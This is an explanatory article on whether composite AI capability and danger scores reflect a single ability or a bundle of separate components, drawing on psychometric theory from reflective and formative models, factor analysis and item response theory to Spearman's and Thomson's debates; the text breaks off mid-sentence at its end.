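# Do composite AI capability scores measure one ability or several inputs that occur together?

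## What a composite capability score is and the two ways to read it

A composite capability score combines the results of several tests of an AI model into a single number. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model three tests: questions about hazardous knowledge (such as how to culture a pathogen), an exercise in planning a long task, and an exercise in using software tools. The model scores 80, 55 and 45 out of 100. The evaluator reports the average, 60, as the model's "danger" score.

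That 60 could mean two things. Perhaps AI models differ in some general competence, and each of the three tests measures it imperfectly. In that case, the average is probably a better measurement of that competence than any single test. Or perhaps there is no such ability, and knowledge, planning and tool use are separate inputs that someone trying to do harm would draw on. Then the 60 is a summary of three different things. The evaluator calculates the average the same way in both cases, and nobody can tell from the 60 alone which case it is.

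### The vocabulary

Psychologists and sociologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, and most of the terms come from their work. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) credit the sociologist H. M. Blalock with first describing the distinction, in 1964.

A *construct* is the attribute that a score represents, such as reasoning ability or the capability to carry out a cyberattack. Petersen's *Constructs*, a chapter of a textbook on psychological assessment, uses the example of depression. A clinician can't measure depression directly, so they rely on observed results, called *indicators*, such as low mood, poor sleep and changes in appetite. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capability as a construct because it can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. A statistical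 model represents the construct with a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable that the analyst infers from the indicators.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could help cause serious harm. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists the best known as deception, autonomous research and development, and assistance to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *headline score* is the single number or level an evaluator gives to summarize a model's capability, and a *profile* reports the components separately.

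A composite needs a rule for combining its indicators. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on risks from advanced models, uses a fairly typical one. It rescales the score on each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to run from 0 to 1, then sorts the benchmarks into a general group, which includes coding and mathematics, and a domain-specific group. Each group contributes half of the final score, and the benchmarks within a group count equally. If one group held ten benchmarks and the other held two, each benchmark in the smaller group would count five times as much as each one in the larger.

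Even a plain average contains choices like this. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper against testing AI with instruments built for humans, uses the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law makes up 85 percent of an average over all the questions in those two subjects. A model that scores 10 points higher than its rival on law and 30 points lower on chemistry comes out about 4 points ahead. Sühr and colleagues see no reason, in advance, why law should be the better sign of general intelligence.

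*Position* (2025), an earlier paper by other researchers, makes a related complaint in asking evaluators to state their theory of capability. It argues that anyone who averages correct answers has already adopted *classical test theory*, though most evaluators never mention the assumption. In this theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and every question is equally informative.

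A headline score can be a maximum instead of an average. In their mathematical model of danger testing, Bova and colleagues place every test on a single scale of severity. A system's result is the highest level at which any test has detected a danger, so it is a lower bound on what the system can do. They present the single scale as an assumption, which they support with what they call tentative evidence that researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve.

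### A fever and a social position

A nurse takes a feverish patient's temperature with four thermometers. All four read high because of the fever, though they differ by a few tenths of a degree. Running one thermometer under hot water would raise its reading without making the patient any sicker.

A *reflective model* is a measurement model in which the construct causes its indicators. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) call the thermometer the classic example in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. They imagine collecting readings from a set of mediocre thermometers at many times and places, then running factor analysis, a standard statistical procedure. The analysis would recover temperature, a real physical quantity that caused the readings.

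The thermometer case is easy partly because nobody doubts that temperature exists. It is much less clear whether a language model has a "reasoning ability" in the same sense. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account of test validity, which requires the construct to exist and to help cause the test results. According to the paper, this requirement is difficult to defend for language models, and an account based on how measurements of different constructs correlate is preferable. In its strongest form, then, the reflective reading of a capability score is a claim about what is inside the AI model.

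Socioeconomic status works the other way round. Researchers commonly build it from a person's income, education and occupation. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, point out that someone who finishes four years of college gains in status even if their job, pay and neighbourhood stay the same. It would be odd to say that the person's status rose first and then caused the degree. A *formative model* is a measurement model in which the components cause or make up the construct. (There are two versions of it, which differ in whether the components account for the construct completely. The equations in the next section separate them.)

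The components of socioeconomic status can also have opposite relationships with the same outcome. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) notes that Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, while Americans with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. People with higher incomes reported less stress, and people with more education reported more. Two researchers can therefore publish contradictory findings about "status" if one measures it by income and the other by education, even if neither makes a calculation error. Antonoplis reviewed 152 psychology articles on the subject and found 147 different ways of measuring status. About 80 percent of the articles offered no theoretical definition of it.

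Socioeconomic status is the textbook example of a formative construct, but whether it is one depends on how a researcher defines it. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, argues that someone who defines status as an underlying social position that shows up in income and schooling could defend a reflective model. Someone who defines it as a tally of resources should build an index and say so. A third researcher might treat income and schooling as causes of a social position that has visible effects, such as how others rate the person, and would need a model with both formative and reflective parts.

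Another of Kruasom's examples, "digital capability", is closer to AI. In an individual, it may be a latent ability that shows up in how well the person does various tasks. In an organisation, it may be a bundle of infrastructure, staff skills, data governance, money and routines, which need not occur together. Kruasom writes about people and firms, so applying this to AI is an inference, but a label like "cyber capability" seems open to the same ambiguity. A language model working with software tools and a human operator resembles the individual in some ways and the organisation in others.

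### The statistical tools

Most of the evidence on whether capability scores reflect one ability comes from a few statistical methods. All of them start from a table with one row per AI model and one column per test.

*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. It is near 1 when the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, near 0 when the scores have no straight-line relation, and negative when strength on one test goes with weakness on the other. It describes differences between models, so it can't be calculated from a single model's scores.

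When one score runs in the opposite direction from the others, averaging them cancels out part of what they share. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports this in a composite of three benchmarks on how models refuse requests, where the average correlation among the three was −0.18. Reversing the score that ran the other way improved the composite without changing the tests.

*Variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and it measures how much the models differ on a test. Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the *share of variance* in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If the tests correlate at 0.6, that share is 36 percent.

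*Principal component analysis* replaces many columns with a few weighted sums. The first principal component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out the most, with a limit on the overall size of the weights because larger weights alone would increase the spread. If three tests are each rescaled to a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.6, the total variance is 3. The first component weights the three tests equally and has a variance of 2.2, or 73 percent of the total.

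*Factor analysis* looks similar and often gives similar rankings, but it starts from the hypothesis that each score is partly due to a common factor, which is a latent variable, and partly due to things specific to that test, including error. The method estimates the factor that would best reproduce the observed correlations. For the same three tests, the common factor accounts for 60 percent of the variance, and the remaining 40 percent is specific to the individual tests. The principal component's figure is higher because a weighted sum of scores includes some of what is specific to each test as well as what the tests share.

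If three tests do not correlate at all, principal component analysis still returns a first component with a third of the variance, because some weighted sum always comes first. Factor analysis finds no common factor, because there are no correlations to explain. This difference is why Edwards (2011) associates reflective measurement with the common factor model and formative measurement with principal components.

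In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst infers the factors from the data, whereas in *confirmatory* factor analysis, the analyst first specifies which tests depend on which factors and then checks how well the data fit. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses the confirmatory form to compare competing theories about how capabilities relate to one another. It analyzes the answers of roughly 4,240 language models to the individual questions of five benchmarks, the largest of which has 11,864 questions.

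*Item response theory* works with individual questions too, and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88 percent chance when its ability is two units higher. Ability and difficulty are estimated together, since a model gets a high ability by answering hard questions correctly and a question gets a high difficulty when able models miss it. With enough answers, one set of values fits the whole table best. Fuller versions add a *discrimination* value for each question, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

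This lets researchers compare AI models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, needs such comparisons because no benchmark covers every model in its data and benchmarks go out of use once models approach the maximum score. The paper fits a variant of item response theory to whole benchmark scores, beginning with ten anchor benchmarks, and obtains one capability number per model. If a model's number is imprecise, the paper moves it toward the typical level for models that entered the market at about the same time.

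Petersen recommends item response theory and factor analysis for reflective constructs, and averages or principal components for formative ones. Researchers don't always match methods to constructs this way. *The Price of Intelligence* describes its estimator as an "aggregator of characteristics", which sounds more like a summary of separate qualities than a claim about one ability inside each model. A researcher can use the mathematics of the reflective model without believing that the latent variable exists, so a paper's method is only weak evidence of which reading its authors intend.

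### What depends on the reading

Of the evaluator's three tests, the tool-use exercise is likely to take the most work, since someone has to build and supervise an environment for the model. Can the evaluator drop it, average the other two scores, and still call the result by the same name? How much would it matter if the missing test were the one on hazardous knowledge instead?

Suppose two other models both average 60. One scores 60 on every component, and the second scores 90 on hazardous knowledge, 80 on planning and 10 on tool use. An arithmetic mean treats them as equal because it is a form of *compensatory aggregation*, in which a high score on one component offsets a low score on another. But strength in knowledge may not make up for a near-inability to use tools if the score is meant to show what somebody could do with the model.

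Suppose a developer updates the model that scored 60 on all three tests, and its average rises to 70. All three scores may have risen by 10 points, or tool use may have gone from 60 to 90 while the other two stayed at 60. For cases like this, Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining a change in the construct and asking whether every indicator would move, then imagining a change in one indicator and asking whether the construct would move. How should someone who sees only the 70 expect the updated model to score on a fourth test that nobody has run?

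## The reflective and formative models in equations

A *structural equation model* is a set of equations describing how latent variables and indicators depend on one another. Its measurement part links each construct to the test scores, and its structural part links the constructs to each other and to outcomes beyond the tests. An evaluator who says that three tests measure "cyber capability" is making a measurement claim. If the evaluator adds that cyber capability raises the chance of a successful intrusion, this is a structural claim, which could be false even if the tests measure a real ability well.

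The reflective and formative models of a composite score differ in their measurement part. The reflective model uses the construct to explain the scores, and the formative model does the reverse.

### One ability behind the scores

The reflective model has a separate equation for each indicator:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is an AI model's score on test i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the latent variable, the one ability behind all the tests. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how many points the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept νᵢ (nu) is the expected score of a model whose ξ is zero, so an easy test has a high intercept. The error εᵢ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, including luck and whatever this test requires that the others don't. Researchers usually assume the errors are unrelated to ξ and to each other.

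Suppose ξ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across AI models, and a planning test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10. A model one standard deviation above average on ξ should score about 60. If it scores 67, its error is 7.

The implications are easiest to see with standardised variables, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The intercepts then vanish, and each loading equals the correlation between the test and the latent variable. For two different tests,

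corr(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cov(λᵢξ + εᵢ, λⱼξ + εⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ

where cov, the covariance, is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. The errors drop out because they are unrelated to anything else, and the variance of ξ is 1. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore give a correlation of 0.72. A third test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate at 0.45 with the first test and at 0.40 with the second.

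Researchers run this calculation backwards to find loadings they can't observe. From the three correlations, λ₁² = 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so λ₁ is 0.9. Two tests would not be enough, because loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, and so do loadings of 0.96 and 0.75. A model is *identified* when the data allow only one set of parameter values. Edwards's *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* gives the usual conditions for the reflective model: at least three indicators, independent errors and a fixed scale for the latent variable. With exactly three indicators, the model fits the data perfectly whether or not it is true, so testing the fit requires a fourth.

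The equation can also be used to predict how the update would affect the AI model's score on a fourth test, which nobody has run. If the update raised ξ by half a standard deviation and the fourth test has a loading of 0.8, the score should rise by 0.4 of a standard deviation on average. That prediction fails if the update only taught the model something specific to one test, because a change in that test's error term leaves ξ and the other scores unchanged.

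### A construct made from its components

The formative model has one equation for the construct:

η = τ + Σ γᵢyᵢ + δ

The construct is η (eta), the yᵢ are scores on the components, and Σ sums the products γᵢyᵢ over all the components. The weight γᵢ (gamma) is how much η rises when component i rises by one unit and the other components stay the same. The intercept τ (tau) sets the zero point. The residual δ (delta) represents all influences on the construct other than the listed components.

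The causal-indicator model includes δ. Setting δ to zero gives the composite model, in which the construct is exactly a weighted combination of its components. The evaluator's average from the previous section is a composite with τ = 0 and three weights of one third, which gives (80 + 55 + 45) / 3 = 60.

Without δ, two AI systems with identical scores on knowledge, planning and tool use have identical composite scores by definition. With δ, the same two systems may differ in their capability to carry out an attack, perhaps because one recovers from failed steps and the other doesn't. An evaluator using the causal-indicator model can therefore misjudge how capable a system is, even after adding up the scores correctly. An evaluator using the composite can add up the scores wrongly or choose a useless combination, but there is nothing else about η to misjudge, because η is defined as the combined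 score.

The formative equation does not explain the components. It takes their correlations as given, so they can be 0.9, zero or −0.5 without contradicting the model. For the same reason, the equation makes no prediction about a fourth test.

The correlations do affect how the construct varies from one AI model to the next:

Var(η) = Σ γᵢ²Var(yᵢ) + 2Σ γᵢγⱼcov(yᵢ, yⱼ) + Var(δ)

where the second sum runs over each pair of components once. Edwards draws an awkward consequence from this formula, which is that a component with a large spread can dominate the construct whatever its nominal weight. Take three uncorrelated tests with standard deviations of 5, 5 and 20 points. Their plain average gets 89 percent of its variance from the third test. If that test is tool use, a league table of AI models by average score is mostly a league table of tool use. Rescaling the tests to equal variances removes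 this particular problem, though someone still has to decide that equal variances are the right choice.

### Dropping a test, internal consistency and error

Can the evaluator drop the expensive tool-use exercise? Under the reflective model, yes, at the price of some precision. The usual statistic here is *Cronbach's alpha*, which for k standardised tests with an average correlation of r is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

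If the tests load equally on one factor, alpha is the share of the variance in their total that comes from that factor. Three tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.64 and have an alpha of 0.84. Dropping one test lowers alpha to 0.78. The score still measures the same ability, and many evaluators would accept the lower alpha to avoid building the third test.

Under the composite model, dropping the exercise produces a different construct. The average of the remaining scores is 67.5 instead of 60, and it covers only knowledge and planning, even if the evaluator keeps the old label. Under the causal-indicator model, the construct stays the same, but the construct-level error, δ, grows, as Henseler (2021) notes in *Model Specification*. Suppose three uncorrelated, standardised components have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for a standardised construct. They explain 77 percent of its variance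 (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16), which leaves 23 percent to δ. Removing the component with the weight of 0.5 raises δ's share to 48 percent.

Alpha is irrelevant to a formative construct. Three uncorrelated components have an alpha of zero but may still be the right ones. Correlation between components is, if anything, a problem, because it makes their separate contributions hard to estimate. When two components correlate at 0.95, the standard errors of their estimated weights are about 3.2 times as large as with no correlation.

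Edwards warns against using alpha to decide which model applies. A badly designed reflective test may produce a low alpha, and formative components may produce a high one if they happen to correlate strongly. Alpha also rises with the number of tests, so ten tests with an average correlation of only 0.2 reach an alpha of 0.71.

A worse mistake is to raise alpha by deleting the indicator that correlates least with the others. Kruasom lists this among the consequences of choosing the wrong measurement model, because the deleted indicator may belong to the construct's domain. For a dangerous capability, the least correlated test might be the one that measures whether a knowledgeable AI model can act on its knowledge. This AI example is an inference from the algebra, since Kruasom writes about social science.

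The models also put measurement error in different places. In the reflective model, every indicator has its own εᵢ, and averaging several indicators cancels part of this error. The formative equation has no error term for the components. Its δ stands for missing causes, so the equation treats each yᵢ as exact, although real scores never are. If the evaluator's tool-use score of 45 came from 9 successes in 20 independent attempts, its standard error is about 11 points, which adds almost 4 points of uncertainty to the average of 60. Kruasom notes that, in general, a composite can be an exact function of its scores while those scores remain unreliable.

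Edwards's remedy is to give each component its own reflective model. The evaluator would run several tool-use tests, estimate a latent tool-use ability from them, do the same for knowledge and planning, and let the three latent abilities determine the overall construct. This requires more testing, but it lets the evaluator distinguish noise in the tests from components missing from the list.

### Why the components cannot supply their own weights

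A researcher cannot estimate the weights (the γs) of a causal-indicator model from its components alone. Suppose the researcher has only the scores of 200 AI models on knowledge, planning and tool use. The correlations among these three components do not depend on the γs, so every possible set of weights fits the data equally well. The same would be true with forty components. In a composite, by contrast, the evaluator can choose the weights, and most evaluators do.

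To learn them, the researcher has to observe what the construct affects. Let z₁ be the success rate in a simulated intrusion, with z₁ = η + ε₁. (The loading of 1 gives η the same scale as the exercise, and the intercepts can be left out.) Substituting the formative equation for η gives

z₁ = Σ γᵢyᵢ + (δ + ε₁)

which is an ordinary regression of intrusion success on the three components. It produces weights, but δ and ε₁ are stuck together in the bracket. The researcher can't separate a missing influence on cyber capability from a quirk of this one exercise, and has no evidence yet that η is anything more than a prediction of z₁.

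A second exercise breaks the tie. Let z₂ = λη + ε₂, and suppose the regressions give these coefficients:

| | Knowledge | Planning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Exercise 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each coefficient for exercise 2 is half the matching one for exercise 1, so λ is 0.5. The leftovers of the two regressions are δ + ε₁ and 0.5δ + ε₂. If ε₁ and ε₂ are unrelated, any covariance between the leftovers must come from δ and equals 0.5 × Var(δ). A covariance of 0.1 would mean that δ has a variance of 0.2, and all the unknowns would then have values.

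This arrangement is a *MIMIC model*, short for multiple indicators and multiple causes. The components cause the construct, and the two exercises are its reflective indicators. If the components affect the exercises only through a single η, the coefficients for one exercise must be proportional to those for the other, which a researcher can check. If exercise 2 had produced coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, no value of λ would have fit them.

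Suitable effects can be hard to find. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families*, a study of intensive-care questionnaires, argues that researchers commonly misspecify such questionnaires by treating the items as reflective when they are causes of satisfaction. Yet only the communication domain of its own family questionnaire arguably has any reflective indicators. In AI evaluation, end-to-end outcomes are the obvious candidates for effects, but developers have far fewer of them than component scores.

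A researcher must also decide which causes belong to the construct. Kruasom cautions that the causes in a MIMIC model may simply be antecedents. More training computation probably raises a language model's cyber capability, but few people would call computation a component of that capability the way knowledge of software flaws is.

### Is formative measurement measurement?

Edwards concludes that researchers should abandon formative models. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox had already raised one of his main objections, *interpretational confounding*, in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007). This occurs when estimation gives a construct a different meaning from the one the researcher assigned to it.

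The MIMIC example shows how this could happen. A second laboratory could test the same three components but use two exercises in deceiving staff by email. It might find coefficients for knowledge, planning and tool use of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in one exercise and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. Both laboratories would call their construct "cyber capability", but it would consist mostly of tool use in the first laboratory and mostly of knowledge in the second. An AI model that is two standard deviations above average in knowledge, average in planning and one standard deviation below average in tool use would score −0.2 at the first laboratory and 1.0 at the second.

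Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, attributes interpretational confounding to a misspecified model rather than to the use of formative indicators. He would be right in the example. If one construct carried all the influence of the components, the weights would keep the same proportions whichever exercises the laboratories chose. The proportions change, so the claim of a single construct is false. Reflective models have the same weakness, since a latent variable estimated from poorly chosen tests can also measure something other than what its label says.

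Howell, Breivik and Wilcox reply in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* that researchers will usually be unable to detect such misspecification or distinguish it from interpretational confounding. They seem right about practice. Each laboratory's pair of exercises satisfies the proportionality condition perfectly, so each laboratory would report an excellent fit. Only someone who put all four exercises in one model would see the conflict. Bollen's logic is stronger here, but his defence is little help to an evaluator who has two outcomes and cannot get more.

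A second, more philosophical objection comes from Edwards, who argues that a cause must be distinct from its effect. If education is part of socioeconomic status, then it doesn't cause that status. He adds that a survey score records someone's education and can't raise their status.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, review seven criticisms of this general kind and find that many confuse causal indicators with the components of a composite. Losing a job and getting divorced, for example, both cause stress, but neither is a part of it. Stress exists separately from these events and has effects such as poor sleep. Edwards's part-and-whole objection is therefore sound for composites but doesn't apply to stress. He is also right to distinguish scores from the things they record, but his own remedy deals with this problem and keeps the formative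 arrows. It drops the assumption that scores are perfect, while latent components still determine the overall construct through weights and a residual. The disagreement is therefore narrower than his call to abandon formative models suggests.

Much of the case against formative models rests on Borsboom's realist account of validity, in which the attribute must exist and help cause the test results. He set it out with Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden in the early 2000s, and *Position*, the paper by Sühr and colleagues on human tests, adopts it. A composite can't meet this requirement because there is no separate attribute to cause anything. In the stress example, poor sleep meets it because stress helps cause poor sleep, but the job loss and the divorce don't because stress didn't cause them. So even in a sound MIMIC model, a realist can reasonably treat only the effects as measurements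 of the attribute and the causes as explanations of it.

But realism also sets a hard standard for reflective scores. Before an average of benchmark scores counts as a measurement of "reasoning ability", a researcher must show that such an ability exists in language models and that it produces the scores. Preferring the reflective model isn't enough. Sühr and colleagues give the example of human working memory, which psychologists proposed as distinct from short-term memory in 1974. It took decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but separate. No comparable body of work exists for the capabilities of language models.

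How people use a composite score matters more than whether they call it a measurement. People can use a price index, for example, without believing that it reflects a hidden attribute. Edwards allows for constructs that are only a combination of their components, and recommends deleting the construct and studying the components together. For AI, that amounts to reporting a profile of component scores.

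A simpler objection of his may be the most useful one for headline scores. He imagines a survey question that asks for one rating of a worker's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. Any competent survey designer would split it into three questions, because a rating of 4 could mean many things. Combining three separate answers afterwards recreates the same ambiguity. A reader who sees only a danger score of 60 faces this ambiguity even if the evaluator chose the components and weights sensibly.

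Other researchers take intermediate positions. Bagozzi (2007), in *On the meaning of formative measurement*, agrees that researchers should prefer reflective models but rejects some of the reasons Howell and his co-authors gave. Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, accepts that theory has to determine whether an indicator is a cause or an effect and that both kinds are open to interpretational confounding, but holds that one article can't settle everything. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* notes that intelligence researchers have rarely adopted formative models, although the idea dates from the 1960s, and says they should test the reflective assumption before relying on it.

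The textbooks differ on the default model for a "capability". Henseler lists capabilities and skills, along with recipes, policies and indices, as concepts that suit a composite, because he regards them as things people have put together. He assigns traits, attitudes and diseases to latent variables. He is writing for business and social researchers, and a language model's capability could plausibly go on either list.

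### VanderWeele's case against both models

The parties to this dispute mostly assume that the construct affects outcomes as a single quantity. VanderWeele (2022), an epidemiologist, argues that data will often contradict this assumption, whether the model is reflective or formative.

He separates two claims that researchers tend to conflate. The basic versions of the models specify only how the construct relates to its indicators, as in the equations above. The structural versions add the assumption that the indicators relate to causes and outcomes only through the construct. Fitting the basic version does not test this assumption. A factor model can fit well even if its latent variable has no effects and each indicator affects the outcome separately.

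The structural version of the reflective model has a consequence that a researcher can check. If an outcome depends only on ξ, and each indicator is just ξ plus error, then

corr(xᵢ, outcome) = λᵢ × corr(ξ, outcome)

so the indicators must be related to the outcome in proportion to their loadings. If ξ correlates with the outcome at 0.5, indicators with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate with it at 0.45 and 0.40. An indicator with a high loading and no relation to the outcome would count against the model.

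VanderWeele reports such a case for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire that researchers normally treat as reflective. Four items are associated with mortality, but the fifth, which asks whether people would want to live much the same life again, shows no clear association. He says formal tests reject the structural interpretation.

His formative example is an index of social integration. In a study of 76,362 nurses, the index was the sum of scores for attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Between 1992 and 2014, nurses in the highest quarter of the index developed coronary heart disease at a rate about 21 percent lower than those in the lowest quarter (hazard ratio 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.88). When each component was analysed separately, attending services more than once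 a week had a hazard ratio of 0.82, and the other three had ratios close to 1, the value that means no difference.

A public-health official who read only the index result might fund community groups, but the component results give little reason to expect that to prevent heart disease. *Social connection and cognitive health*, a 2026 review, says that the Social Integration Index is a composite that assumes equal weights and no measurement error, and that data often violate those assumptions.

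The evidence is observational, and VanderWeele acknowledges that unmeasured differences between the nurses could explain the associations. Two examples are also too few to support his broader conclusion that the causes behind psychological and social constructs are almost always multidimensional. The examples do show that a respectable composite can have a clear relationship with an outcome when most of its components don't. The nurses' study would not have revealed this if it had reported only the index.

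VanderWeele thinks researchers can keep using composites. He accepts an average as an outcome if its users value the items equally, but he is concerned about composites that stand in for causes. He proposes interpreting the relation between a composite and an outcome as a comparison in an imaginary trial. Each participant in one arm receives an underlying state drawn at random from the people who score, say, 7, and each participant in the other arm receives one from the people who score 6. The comparison is meaningful, but it depends on which states are common at each score.

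That interpretation applies easily to AI, though VanderWeele doesn't discuss AI. A danger score matters mainly as a predictor of harm, the role that worries him. Suppose models scoring 70 have so far done more damage in simulated attacks than models scoring 60, and most of the models at 70 were strong in tool use. A new model that reaches 70 through hazardous knowledge comes from a different mixture, so the earlier difference may be a poor guide to how much damage it would do.

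### The models in AI evaluation

The May 2026 revision of *Position* presents both equations for an audience of AI researchers. The main argument and the worked example use the reflective equation, while the formative equation appears only in an appendix, next to a diagram of the two models.

The argument depends on *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant across two groups if members with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. To check this with the reflective equation, a researcher compares the loadings and intercepts for people with those for language models. If they differ, a score of 60 doesn't mean the same thing for a person as for a language model.

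Sühr and colleagues used the example of an item from a standard personality questionnaire, in which respondents rate how far they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the answers. When the researchers gave the full questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the item's loading on the corresponding dimension was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variance, and the item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism, at 0.24.

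This is good evidence that the item doesn't work for GPT-4 as it does for people, but weak evidence about language models in general, because it covers only one item and one old model. The researchers also treated repeated runs of that model as a population of individuals, which they call disputable, and they had to exclude 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

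The paper extends the worry to comparisons between language models. Developers fine-tune their models (train them further on selected material) to different degrees and on different data, so Sühr and colleagues say that researchers cannot assume invariance between models. For example, a developer that trains its models heavily on tool-use exercises may raise their tool-use intercept in the equation. One of those models would then score higher on the exercise than a rival with the same ξ.

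Sühr and colleagues do not fit a formative model to any AI data or analyse a dangerous capability. Doing both would require component scores for many AI models and at least two end-to-end outcomes for each. A third or fourth outcome would be worth collecting, because a set of weights can fit two outcomes but not the others.

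## Why correlated scores do not show a single ability

Most researchers who ask whether a capability score reflects one ability work with a table of test scores rather than several end-to-end outcomes. They usually find that AI models that do well on one test also do well on the others. This correlation alone does not show that one ability produces all the scores. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about the same inference from people's test scores.

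### Spearman's inference

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how clever schoolchildren were with how finely they could discriminate sounds, lights and weights. He judged cleverness by school rank, teachers' impressions and another child's opinion of who had common sense. In a village school, the average correlation between a measure of cleverness and a measure of discrimination was 0.38.

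The correlation of 0.38 between cleverness and discrimination is modest, but Spearman's measures were noisy. Different measures of cleverness correlated with each other at only 0.55, and those of discrimination at 0.25. Spearman corrected for the noise by dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. So what the measures of cleverness had in common seemed to be exactly what the measures of discrimination had in common. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

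The words in brackets leave open the question that matters here, and Spearman declined to discuss in that paper what the function was. He later proposed that it was a kind of mental energy, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues recount in their 2006 paper, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They distinguish two meanings of *g*, the usual symbol for the general factor in human test scores. *Psychometric g* is the result of a factor analysis and summarises the correlations. *Psychological g* is a real quantity inside people that causes them. Psychometric *g* is well established, but psychological *g* is disputed.

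If every correlation in a table is positive, factor analysis can always extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test, as Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory*. This is a mathematical necessity, so finding such a factor adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman's better argument relied on the pattern of the correlations. If one common cause produces them, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that cause, and any two columns of the correlation table are proportional. Psychologists called this pattern a *hierarchy*. Spearman held that causes shared by only some of the tests would instead produce clusters of high correlations.

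Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built a counterexample out of dice. He imagined ten "tests", each scored by adding up a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, so a high throw raised all of those scores together. For two tests with 20 and 21 dice, 5 of them shared, the expected correlation is

5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244

Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards a single test and 36 towards more than one. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so the arrangement contained nothing like a general factor.

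Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. A value of 1 was supposed to prove a general factor. The dice scores gave 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version of the criterion. Thomson calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand test-takers to begin to distinguish his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

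Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that a criterion can't prove a general factor if such an arrangement satisfies it. He was right about the criterion, but a special arrangement is not a very likely explanation for the correlations among nearly all mental tests.

His later *sampling theory* doesn't need one. It treats the mind as a large pool of small, independent elements called bonds, and each test draws on some of them at random. Suppose there are N equally important bonds, and two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of them. On average the tests have Np₁p₂ bonds in common, so the dice formula gives

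r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

This formula has the same form as the one-factor model, with √p in place of each loading. A test that draws on 81 percent of the bonds and another that draws on 64 percent should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same correlation that a single ability would produce with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. Kovacs and Conway cite a later mathematical demonstration that statistics can't distinguish the two theories.

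*A gaggle of g's*, an article on the dispute, unflatteringly calls Thomson's campaign against Spearman a "fusillade" of reformulations of an argument that Thomson thought decisive. But in 1916 Thomson claimed less than some of his readers have. He said only that the calculations left open whether general ability exists, and he warned against concluding that it is a fiction.

### Abilities that help each other grow

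In Thomson's theory the tests overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues produced a general factor from abilities that do not overlap at all but help one another develop. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. They call this *mutualism* and borrow the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence. Each ability xᵢ grows according to

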